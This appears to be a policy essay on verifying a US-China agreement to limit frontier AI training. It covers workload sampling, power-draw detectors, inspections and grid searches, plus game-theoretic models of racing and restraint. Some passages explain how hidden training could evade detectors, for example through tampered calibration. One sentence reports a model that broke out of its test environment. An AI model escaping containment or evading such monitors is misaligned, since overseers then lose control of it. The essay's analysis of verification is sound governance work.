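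- Every check recognises an illicit task. If only half do, the 95 percent falls to 78.

The longer a violation runs, the more likely sampling is to catch it. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 H100s secretly devotes 100 of them, or 0.1 percent, to training. At 40 percent of top speed, those chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^24 operations. A verifier who checked 300 tasks a day would have a 95 percent chance of catching the violation within ten days, when the run was about 3 percent complete. Under the assumptions above, sampling is a strong defence against long violations inside a monitored building, and a violator would do better to keep the work out of the records.

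### A jointly trusted data centre

The reruns need a secure site, because the operator will have to bring in model files worth billions of dollars and the verifier may have secrets too. For example, a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons contains dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build, guard and inspect together, without either being able to read the other's data. The operator supplies the real model, the hash confirms that it is the one in service, and the agreed tests run on it. This is the most direct way to show that a model passed its tests before use, but it can't reveal a second model that the operator never recorded.

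Cankaya would put the sealed rooms inside each monitored data centre instead, so that confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Each side would bring its own computers and compare results. This avoids having to agree on one building in one country, but every large site would need a room and guards. Both designs depend on mutually trusted computing infrastructure, which Scher and Thiergart called "a tall order".

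### Power readings from known chips

Power meters could help find work that isn't in the records. An external sensor has the advantage that its readings don't pass through any hardware or software the operator controls.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of a single H200 chip and built a detector from examples of declared inference and idling, but none of training. The detector flagged anything unfamiliar. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. However, the model on the chip had only 168 million parameters, and the methods used to hide training were not designed to evade this detector.

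The monitor's weak point was calibration. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed a disguised training run entirely and gave the verifier no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the calibration closely and keep testing the monitor with known training runs.

Earlier programs learned from labelled examples of training instead. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, achieved 97 percent accuracy using supply current, and that Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98 percent using readings from the chips. When a light form of training was mixed with other work, a disguise Kimpson did not try, detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent for Gargiulo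 and Kulp and to 43 percent for Rahman and Tajdari. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98 percent with an additional test.

Measuring how much computation took place is a separate problem from recognising training. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a power record could not rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed. The energy an operation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. On Nvidia A100 chips, the share was 1.16 in the worst case, more than the machine's declared capacity, because hidden work can use a faster and less precise format. The share fell to 0.059 in the most restricted case, where verifiers could rerun the declared work under the observed conditions.

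That is a large improvement but may not be enough. If the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, it would leave room for about 1.8 × 10^26 hidden operations a year, roughly 180 times the draft agreement's limit. A power meter can alert inspectors to suspicious activity and narrow down how much work is missing from the records, but it can't enforce a limit that low on its own.

### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

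Human inspectors could start work much sooner than new equipment could be ready. They could visit declared data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. They would learn where the chips are, but could not easily tell whether the chips were training a model or running one, because a rack looks much the same either way.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes can cover all four claims, and they are among the few ways to check a ban on research. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use, but can't say how effective they would be, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. To take invented numbers, if 200 people know and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 percent chance that someone will. In practice the chances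 wouldn't be independent, because a government running a secret project would choose reliable staff, watch them and punish anyone who talked.

Baker and colleagues count personnel-based methods among six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented. Harack and colleagues trust evidence from people less and would not base an agreement on it alone. They have the better case, at least when the state being verified can threaten its own witnesses.

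States also have a fallback that needs almost no technology. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that if they don't trust chip monitoring, they could show each other everything their chips are doing or, as a last resort, disconnect the chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. Governments could therefore verify a shutdown of known data centres long before they could verify selective limits, but they would lose the income from inference. Better equipment would mainly let them keep running the chips while proving that they were not using them for training.

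### Looking for undeclared sites

According to Parshall, of the Canary Institute, satellites can readily detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts. A hidden run of 10^27 operations over two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only around fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough to conceal that much power use within their own.

Small clusters are harder to detect. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, about as much as 20 American households. In a sample of buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, fewer than one in a hundred had such a steady load, so a cluster with its own electricity meter would stand out. Utilities have already found loads of this size. By Parshall's estimate, cannabis growers in British Columbia were once stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts,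 and the local utility cut the theft by more than 80 percent with the help of extra meters.

A cluster that shared a much larger business's electricity meter would not show up directly. Inspectors would have to visit possible hosts, which Parshall estimates would take about 30,000 visits a year in many scenarios, similar to the number of workplace-safety inspections in the United States. The analysis leaves out off-grid sites that generate their own power.

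Parshall focuses mainly on well-funded private violators, but a government hiding its own clusters could falsify its utilities' data before sharing it. Satellites avoid this problem because the monitoring side controls them, but they can't see inside an ordinary warehouse. Scher and Thiergart therefore have more confidence in tracking chips from the few factories that make them. That works best for future production, and governments would still have to find the chips already sold.

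### Six tests of readiness

Before relying on any combination of these methods, a government could put it through six tests.

**Coverage.** A violator will use whatever the system leaves out, so monitoring a high percentage of chips may not be enough. Suppose a country has the equivalent of 2 million H100s and inspectors monitor 95 percent of them perfectly. The other 100,000 are still five times as many as the hidden run of 10^27 operations would need.

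**Timely detection.** Engineers should estimate the chance of detection separately for each way of cheating and judge the system by the lowest estimate. Random checks might expose a violation in a monitored building within days, but Parshall's target for finding a hidden network is two years, which may be too late if a lead of a few months matters.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip is too little evidence to establish the true rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Any large system would need a way to combine signals before alerting an inspector. Cankaya also wants the two sides to agree beforehand on stages of disclosure and investigation, ending in a finding of either technical error or deliberate cheating. Without agreed stages, a violator could pass off every discovery as a malfunction.

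The two sides would have to set a limit on how much the verification equipment could leak about models, customers and military work, and then measure whether it stayed within that limit.

**Time to install.** Cankaya aims for a system that can be installed in weeks or months, using parts suppliers already make, at less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 percent. Harack and colleagues think engineers might need only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy devices outside the chip. That estimate fits the definition of deployment-ready only if most of the design work is done before the decision.

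States could build a copy of the system and practise attacking it in secret, as Cankaya notes, and then use only the attacks that work reliably. A convincing test of the system therefore needs skilled attackers who have plenty of time and are independent of the builder.

### Readiness in December 2026

No complete system has passed these tests. The parts are at very different stages:

| Part | Furthest stage |
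|---|---|
| Counting and guarding declared chips | Usable now, if governments grant access |
| Confidential computing | On sale and demonstrated, but not secure enough against a major state |
| Power sensors | Measurements on individual chips |
| Search for hidden clusters through the grid | Analysis of existing data, and past success against electricity theft |
| Recomputation from network taps | Pilot in progress |
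| Secure gateway for all traffic | Paper design and a slow software simulation |
| Jointly trusted data centre for rival states | Paper only |
| Combined system for a whole country | Paper only |

Cankaya and colleagues ran their gateway simulation at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They cite faster equipment that others have built for similar tasks and expect a small demonstration to take only a few engineers a few months.

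The recomputation pilot belongs to Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes network taps on a rack of H200s and a method for checking a model's outputs despite small numerical differences between runs, but it reports no recomputation results. Amodo's equipment did produce Kimpson's power measurements, which are published evidence about spotting hidden training, though only on one chip.

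The start-up Lucid Computing is concentrating on hostile testing. Its paper *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, using two servers with 16 H100 chips in total. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. Lucid's targets include estimating computation from power use with an error of no more than 10 percent and detecting any unauthorised move of the chips. The institute will keep its attack plan from Lucid, and the partners have promised to publish failures as well as successes.

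Lucid Computing has no test results to report yet and says the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. Lucid also cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that recomputation algorithms had advanced well but much of the work of turning them into a usable system had not. Amodo rated tap installation, physical security and the security of recomputation servers as not on track, and reported that hostile testing of recomputation had not started.

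In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers reached a cautious joint position in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum. They discuss verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and conclude that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. The paper shows that experts from both countries can discuss the problem in the same terms, but it doesn't commit either government to anything.

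In what is still the most useful forecast, from July 2025, Harack and colleagues at Oxford judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few. For AI in weapons, they expected even five years of work to allow only limited verification. These estimates assume that governments want the system enough to build and install it, so the years count from when that effort begins.

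## Leaders who want to win the race

Better detection lowers the trust a leader needs before holding back. But that result comes from a model in which both leaders, like Rousseau's hunters, most prefer restraint on all sides. Donald Trump does not seem to have that preference. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in" (Prescott 2026, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*). If he meant it, the argument for verification tools fails, because its first premise is that leaders in both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

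### Fear, the lead and the benefits

A government may race because it expects its rival to race and fears the result. US Vice President JD Vance gave this reason when he asked whether China would pause if America did. Verification tools address this motive directly because a government that can see its rival holding back has less to fear from doing the same.

A government may also want to be ahead because a lead brings influence, sales and military options. These benefits grow if the rival stops, so evidence that the rival is complying would not remove this motive and might make cheating more attractive.

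Fear of a rival is hard to separate from the desire for a lead, because a lead also offers protection. In *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, Anthropic urged the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It argued that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to skip safety precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate, and that safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large advantage. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits if they stay behind, though its chief executive has since called for a slowdown under certain conditions.

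Governments also expect benefits from AI that don't depend on what their rivals do, such as faster growth, better medicine or firmer control of their own populations. Xi Jinping told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that AI and the digital economy were "the engines of innovation-driven growth" (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). Knowing what the Americans are training would not change whether AI would make Chinese factories more productive.

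Verification can still help indirectly with leaders who want to win. It can make limits more selective, so that a country can stop training larger models and keep most of the economic benefit of the models it already has.

### When cheating is tempting

A leader who wants to be ahead may still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but would like racing alone best. We can represent this by raising the value of racing alone from 2 to 4 and leaving the other values unchanged (3 if both restrain, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining alone). As before, *t* is the probability that the rival restrains and *d* is the probability of timely detection, after which both sides race.

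Racing against a rival that restrains is now worth 1 × *d* + 4(1 − *d*), or 4 − 3*d*. The expected values of the two choices are:

- Restrain: 3*t* + *d*(1 − *t*)
- Race: (4 − 3*d*)*t* + 1(1 − *t*)

Restraint is at least as good when 3*t* + *d* − *dt* ≥ 1 + 3*t* − 3*dt*. The 3*t* cancels, which leaves *d* + 2*dt* ≥ 1, or

*t* ≥ (1 − *d*) / (2*d*).

If *d* is below one third, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so a leader would cheat even if certain that the rival would hold back. When *d* is 0.5, the leader needs a trust level of 0.5. When *d* is 0.8, the leader needs only 0.125, slightly more than the 0.1 that a merely fearful leader needs. Good tools therefore make more difference to tempted leaders than to fearful ones, who might have held back without them.

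The result depends on how large the prize is. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of US policy, describes a widespread belief in Washington that the first country to reach human-level general AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If racing alone is worth 10, restraint is still possible at a *d* of 0.8, but only with a trust of 0.5, and it is impossible at a *d* of 0.75. A leader who believed in a prize of that size would need to know the detection rate very precisely, and no one could give a rate that precise for a system that had never faced a real violator.

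### When a leader would rather race

Now suppose that a leader values mutual racing at 3 and mutual restraint at only 2, perhaps because the leader expects great benefits from AI and thinks the dangers are exaggerated. Racing alone is still worth 4 and restraining alone 0. Restraint is then never the better choice, whatever the value of *d*. If the rival restrains, the leader gets 2 from restraint and at least 3 from racing, even if detection is certain. If the rival races, the leader gets 3*d* from restraint, which is never more than the 3 from racing.

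| The leader | Both restrain | Races alone | Both race | Restrains alone | Trust needed without detection | Trust needed when *d* is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears the rival | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Is tempted to cheat | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No trust is enough | 0.125 |
| Sees an enormous prize | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | No trust is enough | 0.5 |
| Would rather race | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | No trust is enough | No trust is enough |

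Verification can help when leaders are tempted to cheat on an agreement they want, but better detection can't restrain a leader who doesn't want the agreement.

Selective limits are a partial exception, because they change what restraint is worth. Suppose a leader rated mutual restraint at 2 only because a crude agreement would shut down useful data centres. If precise equipment kept them running, that rating might rise to 3.5. The leader would then prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing and, with *d* at 0.8, would restrain once trust reached about 0.67, which is demanding but no longer impossible. Such equipment would not make restraint more attractive to a leader who objected to slowing the frontier itself.

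### Who would stay ahead

Two leaders who both want to slow down still have to agree on where each country ends up. The bargaining range, the set of agreements that both sides prefer to no agreement, may be empty.

In an invented example, American leaders expect an unrestrained race to give them a 12-month lead. They would give up four months of it for a slowdown they could verify, so they would accept a lead of eight months or more. Chinese leaders expect to trail by six months and would accept four more for the same slowdown, so they would agree to an American lead of up to ten. The bargaining range is therefore eight to ten months. Without verification, a slowdown might be worth only one month to each side. The Americans would then insist on a lead of at least 11 months and the Chinese would accept at most seven, which leaves no bargaining range.

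Verification can't make a deal possible if the two sides' forecasts are too far apart. For example, the Americans might expect to be 18 months ahead while the Chinese expect to be only three months behind. If a fully reliable slowdown is worth four months of lead to each side, the Americans would still want a lead of at least 14 months, and the Chinese would accept being at most seven months behind.

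Each side can find evidence for its own forecast. Americans can point to their lead in chips. Anthropic cited an analysis that put Huawei's output, measured by total processing performance, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and projected 2 percent for 2027. It also cited an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. The gap in models is much smaller, which supports the Chinese forecast. Even Anthropic described the American lead in models as at least several months.

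A gap in compute this large makes the form of a limit very important. Suppose the United States has 11 units of compute and China has one. If both freeze or both cut their compute by half, the ratio stays at 11 to 1. If they agree on a common ceiling of two units, the United States has to switch off nine while China could double its compute. Inspectors could check any of these rules by counting chips, but the count would not help negotiators choose between them.

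This is the core of the writer Friedman's objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. *AI 2040* is a scenario that recommends "Plan A", a verified agreement between the United States and China. According to Friedman, the plan attracts Beijing by offering access to algorithms, time for Chinese firms to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier, but these are the concessions most likely to make Washington refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment enforced by technology. Friedman also thinks that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a stronger international one that exposes their research and constrains their armed forces.

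The objection is strongest against a single grand bargain, and Friedman does not extend it to every form of cooperation. Friedman would start with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that each side can take back. The measures Friedman considers worth trying include notifications, visits to declared civilian clusters and conditional relief from export controls. Such small steps do not settle which country will finish first, so neither has to accept second place to begin.

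The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would put pressure on Beijing instead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. (Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development.) They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal. The most obvious thing to throttle is the supply of advanced chips and of the machines that make them.

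In the model, a threat like this lowers the value of mutual racing. Take a Chinese leader who values mutual racing at 3 and mutual restraint at 2. Verification tools alone would not persuade this leader to stop racing. If throttling cuts the value of mutual racing to 1, mutual restraint becomes the better outcome. But racing alone is still worth 4 if nobody notices, so without detection the leader would sign the agreement and break it. With both the threat and the tools, the required trust is (1 − *d*) / (2*d* − 1), which is about 0.33 when *d* is 0.8. No level of trust is enough when *d* is below two thirds.

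For the threat to work, Beijing must also believe that the United States won't carry it out if China agrees. The Cairo Review's essay lists American controls on chips since October 2022, each wider than the last. If Chinese leaders expect further tightening whatever they do, they gain nothing by giving in. The United States would have to promise to hold back or loosen controls that many American politicians value for their own sake, which raises Friedman's problem of concessions that Washington can't accept. The pressure would also give China another reason to build its own chips, and having them would weaken the threat.

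### American words and American policy

In the UN speech, Prescott reports, Trump compared worries about AI safety to climate change and other things he calls "hoaxes", and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Two days later, before meeting Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also" and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice), according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow anything to "control and stifle" AI, and said he was proud that his country led the world in it (Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026)).

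Anadolu reports that Trump opposed "globalist" regulation in that speech, while IANS reports the word as "robust". If he dislikes global institutions, he might still make a private bargain with Xi, but if he dislikes strict rules, they would have little to bargain about. His September post supports the "robust" reading, because he wrote it about a meeting between two presidents, with no global institution involved.

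American policy is less consistent than the speeches. In April 2025 the government banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. By November 2026 it was licensing the stronger H200 while tightening the rules on chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy and that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on anything better, AsiaOne reported. A government motivated only by fear, or determined to maximise its lead, probably wouldn't sell its rival such useful hardware. The sales look more like a compromise between keeping the lead and making money, or an attempt to keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers.

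Prescott notes that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration also severely restricted the release of Anthropic's Fable model, then quickly lifted the restrictions. The episode shows that the administration will sometimes slow an American company, though not for long.

Some of Trump's supporters want to combine racing with limited cooperation. Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, proposed a "competition floor" in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. Above the floor, the United States would tighten export controls and compete without restraint on models, chips and market share. Below it, the two governments would cooperate against the use of AI as a weapon and against systems that escape human control. Verification tools might help with that narrow cooperation. But if making frontier models more capable is what creates the danger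 of losing control, the two halves of the plan conflict, because the measures that would reduce the danger are the ones Beall wants to exclude.

### Chinese words and Chinese policy

Xi talks more about safety. At the White House in September he urged both countries to keep AI under "human control", according to The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship'* (2026). In May he had called on them to be "partners, not rivals". These statements don't commit China to training smaller models or using fewer chips. A country that was behind and wanted its rival to slow down could also make them, whatever it thought of the risks.

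Xi used more competitive language when he spoke to the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, quotes him telling officials to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and core technologies and to "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China wants complete dominance of the most important technologies. Xi's words also fit the more modest aim of no longer depending on suppliers that a rival government can cut off.

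If China wants self-reliance because it fears American controls, a reliable agreement might ease that fear. The Cairo Review's essay supports this view, arguing that American controls and talk of decisive advantage turned the arms race into a self-fulfilling prophecy. But Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its "Made in China 2025" strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls. The controls therefore did not create the ambition, though we can't tell from the dates how much they strengthened it. Friedman writes that the Party considers self-reliance essential to its own survival, to economic growth and to a modern army. If so, China would pursue it under almost any agreement.

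The weak demand for American chips is consistent with this. Bessent attributed it to Chinese efforts to build a complete chip industry at home, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Buying more H200s would have been the obvious choice for a government that cared only about catching up quickly. Whatever the reason for the weak demand, the dispute over chips and export controls continued despite the friendly atmosphere of the Shenzhen summit (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

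In Beijing, Party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and security strategists complained to Beall about export controls, limits on remote access to chips and the blacklisting of Chinese firms, then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. When Beall mentioned that the Americans and Soviets had taken more than a decade to build up nuclear coordination, someone replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark, retold by an American who favours tough competition. But someone who thinks the weaker party to an arms agreement ends up losing would ask about the terms before asking about inspections.

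### How much the talk shows

Many observers believe Trump and Xi when they say they won't slow AI development. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reported that both had rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow down. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, interpreted the September summit as a clear message that neither government intends to slow down.

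Leaders who want a verified slowdown but think it impossible may talk like leaders who don't want one. A president who secretly wanted mutual restraint but thought it impossible would gain little by admitting it, and might weaken American companies and the country's negotiating position. Suppose an observer initially thinks a president is equally likely to accept or refuse a verified slowdown. If a willing president who saw no such deal on offer would talk as Trump does 80 percent of the time, and an unwilling one would do so 95 percent of the time, then hearing that talk should lower the observer's estimate of the chance that the president is willing only from 50 percent to about 46 percent.

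The reasons leaders give are better evidence of their motives than the conclusions they reach. Vance's reason for racing would disappear if China verifiably paused. Trump calls safety concerns a hoax and treats AI as a source of national pride, so he would have nothing to gain from a pause even if China kept its word. If he were only pessimistic about verification, he would have no need to dismiss the danger too. On the public evidence, Trump in late 2026 more closely resembles the leader who would rather race than the one who is tempted to cheat. Xi is harder to place, because his support for safety and his drive for self-reliance are both compatible with several motives.

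A conditional offer, such as a promise to cap training runs if the other side accepts inspections, would distinguish the two kinds of leader. An unwilling leader would hesitate to make one, since the rival might agree. The steps the two governments have taken so far don't require either to slow its AI development. Besides the channel for AI incidents, they agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), which suggests that both fear accidents.

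Leaders may also not have settled preferences. OpenAI researchers interviewed senior figures in American national security for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) and found deep uncertainty. None of the interviewees claimed to know the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, said that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI "will end the human race" and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, put more weight on adoption than on the technology itself, as Paul Scharre does. The interviewees would not decide on an agreement themselves, and the researchers worked for a company in the race, so the interviews are better evidence of doubt about what AI will do than of any wish for restraint.

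The model can include this kind of doubt. Suppose a leader believes the world is dangerous with probability *q* and benign otherwise. In a dangerous world, mutual restraint is worth 3 and mutual racing is worth 1. In a benign world, mutual restraint is worth 2 and mutual racing is worth 3. The expected value of mutual restraint is then 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*, and that of mutual racing is *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*, so the leader prefers mutual restraint when *q* is above one third.

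Verification tools would not change *q*, which depends on evidence about AI itself. Some of that evidence came in September, during the week of Xi's visit to Washington. Prescott reports that OpenAI announced it had paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment, and that Trump still wanted to leave AI as it was. Two months later, in the Shenzhen speech where he promised to block controls, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that "we have to be very careful in managing those bad elements".

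## Whether seeing a rival clearly slows a race

In some conditions, a clearer view of the rival speeds up the race. The second premise of the argument for verification tools implies that it should slow the race, because the premise is that doubt about the rival stops leaders from holding back.

### Compliance and progress

Verification can show whether a rival is complying with a rule. It can also show how many chips the rival has, how capable its unreleased models are, and how soon it might take the lead. The detection rate *d* in the earlier model covers only compliance, so a leader in that model never learns who is ahead.

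Checking whether a rival is complying with a limit is different from learning how capable its models are. Inspectors could confirm that every Chinese training run was below an agreed limit without learning how good the resulting models were, and American spies could obtain a Chinese model's test results even if no limit existed. But if the limit were on capability itself, inspectors would have to measure progress to check compliance.

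Experts disagree about whether knowing a rival's progress calms a race. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that rivals miscalculate more because they are uncertain about each other than because either is powerful. She therefore thinks fast development that rivals can observe may be safer than slow development in secret. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed itself is the danger because competitors cut corners on safety.

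### Speed against safety

The simplest model of that trade-off comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
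4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* measures enmity: when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each know the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. To win, the laggard must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard gives up if (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if the lead is large enough, which means it must take large risks when its lead is small.

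If each team knows only its own capability, it can't adjust to the size of the lead. With µ at 2 and *e* at 1, the formula given by Armstrong and colleagues sets a team's safety at half its capability. For a leader with a capability of 1.1, the chance of disaster is then:

| Rival's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (a close race) | 45% | 90% |
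| 0.1 (a lopsided race) | 45% | 0% |

When teams can see each other's capabilities, a lopsided race becomes safe but a close one becomes far more dangerous. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is 33 percent when capabilities are private and 42 percent when they are public. It is zero if the teams don't know their own capabilities either, because each then has an even chance of winning and the added risk from cutting safety would cancel out the gain.

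Public information is sometimes safer than private. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 1, the chance of disaster is 42 percent when capabilities are public and 56 percent when they are private. Teams in this model also make only one choice and can't negotiate. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy may make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs, so hiding progress could remove a better way out of the race.

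### How much a small lead matters

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added to the model. If state *i* has performance *k*ᵢ, meaning its capability minus its safety level, its chance of beating state *j* is

e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ)),

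where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 percent when *m* is 6, and 88 percent when *m* is 20.

Luck weakens the reason to cut corners in a close race, because a little extra speed no longer guarantees victory. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above that. Higher enmity also makes the race more dangerous, whatever the states know.

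Their account of the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, scientists estimated that a bomb would need anywhere from one pound to 44 tons of uranium, and some were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the remaining steps were much clearer, and the American government was spending heavily to finish first. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Yet the American project continued to take unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was apparent.

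The lopsided race is safe only if the laggard gives up, and people who fall behind may not do so. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and those who were ahead chose it less often. This was an exploratory finding from a stylised game, but it casts doubt on the idea that a country will relax once it sees it is losing.

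Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the laggard won't use a risky technology before it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. When the rivals are bitter enemies, a wide gap between leader and laggard may be more dangerous than a narrow one, according to related work by Stafford and others that Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise.

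### When progress is what the rule limits

Neither of these information models includes an agreement. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can slow down together and return to racing if one speeds up. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances steadily, and disaster is a risk whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. Pacing means keeping level with safety research. A firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result.

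During that delay, a firm that cheats can build a lead and keep it even after its rival finds out and starts racing. Whether pacing can last depends on how long the delay is and how dangerous the technology is. To put invented numbers into their formula, suppose that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about 30 percent and lowers its rival's by about 20 percent. Suppose also that future profits are discounted at 15 percent a year and that safety research moves at half of full speed.

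| Disaster rate once AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None: pacing fails however short the delay |
| 6% a year | About 1 year |
| 10% a year | Nearly 6 years |
| 15% a year or more | Any delay |

Faster information matters only in the middle of this table. If the danger is low, both firms prefer to race, like the leader in the earlier model whom no detection rate could restrain. If it is high, neither firm gains by cheating even when the other can't see it. At moderate danger, faster information can make pacing possible, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. But both firms may still race however short the delay is, since a firm that expects its rival to race may do best to race too.

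A partial improvement in detection can make a race worse. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology for good, and each fears that the other may be the type that never stops. When news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster. Faster news makes it more tempting to wait for the other firm to stop first. If trust is at a middling level, this can keep both firms from stopping early when they otherwise would have, and only still faster detection gets them to stop early again. A government that installed half-finished verification tools might therefore see less restraint than one that had none.

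### The missile gap

In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country's factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped the Americans would conclude that they were too far behind to compete. Instead, the United States built missiles faster. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing the true numbers. Later events provide a partial test of this, because the United States learned most of the truth in 1961 anyway.

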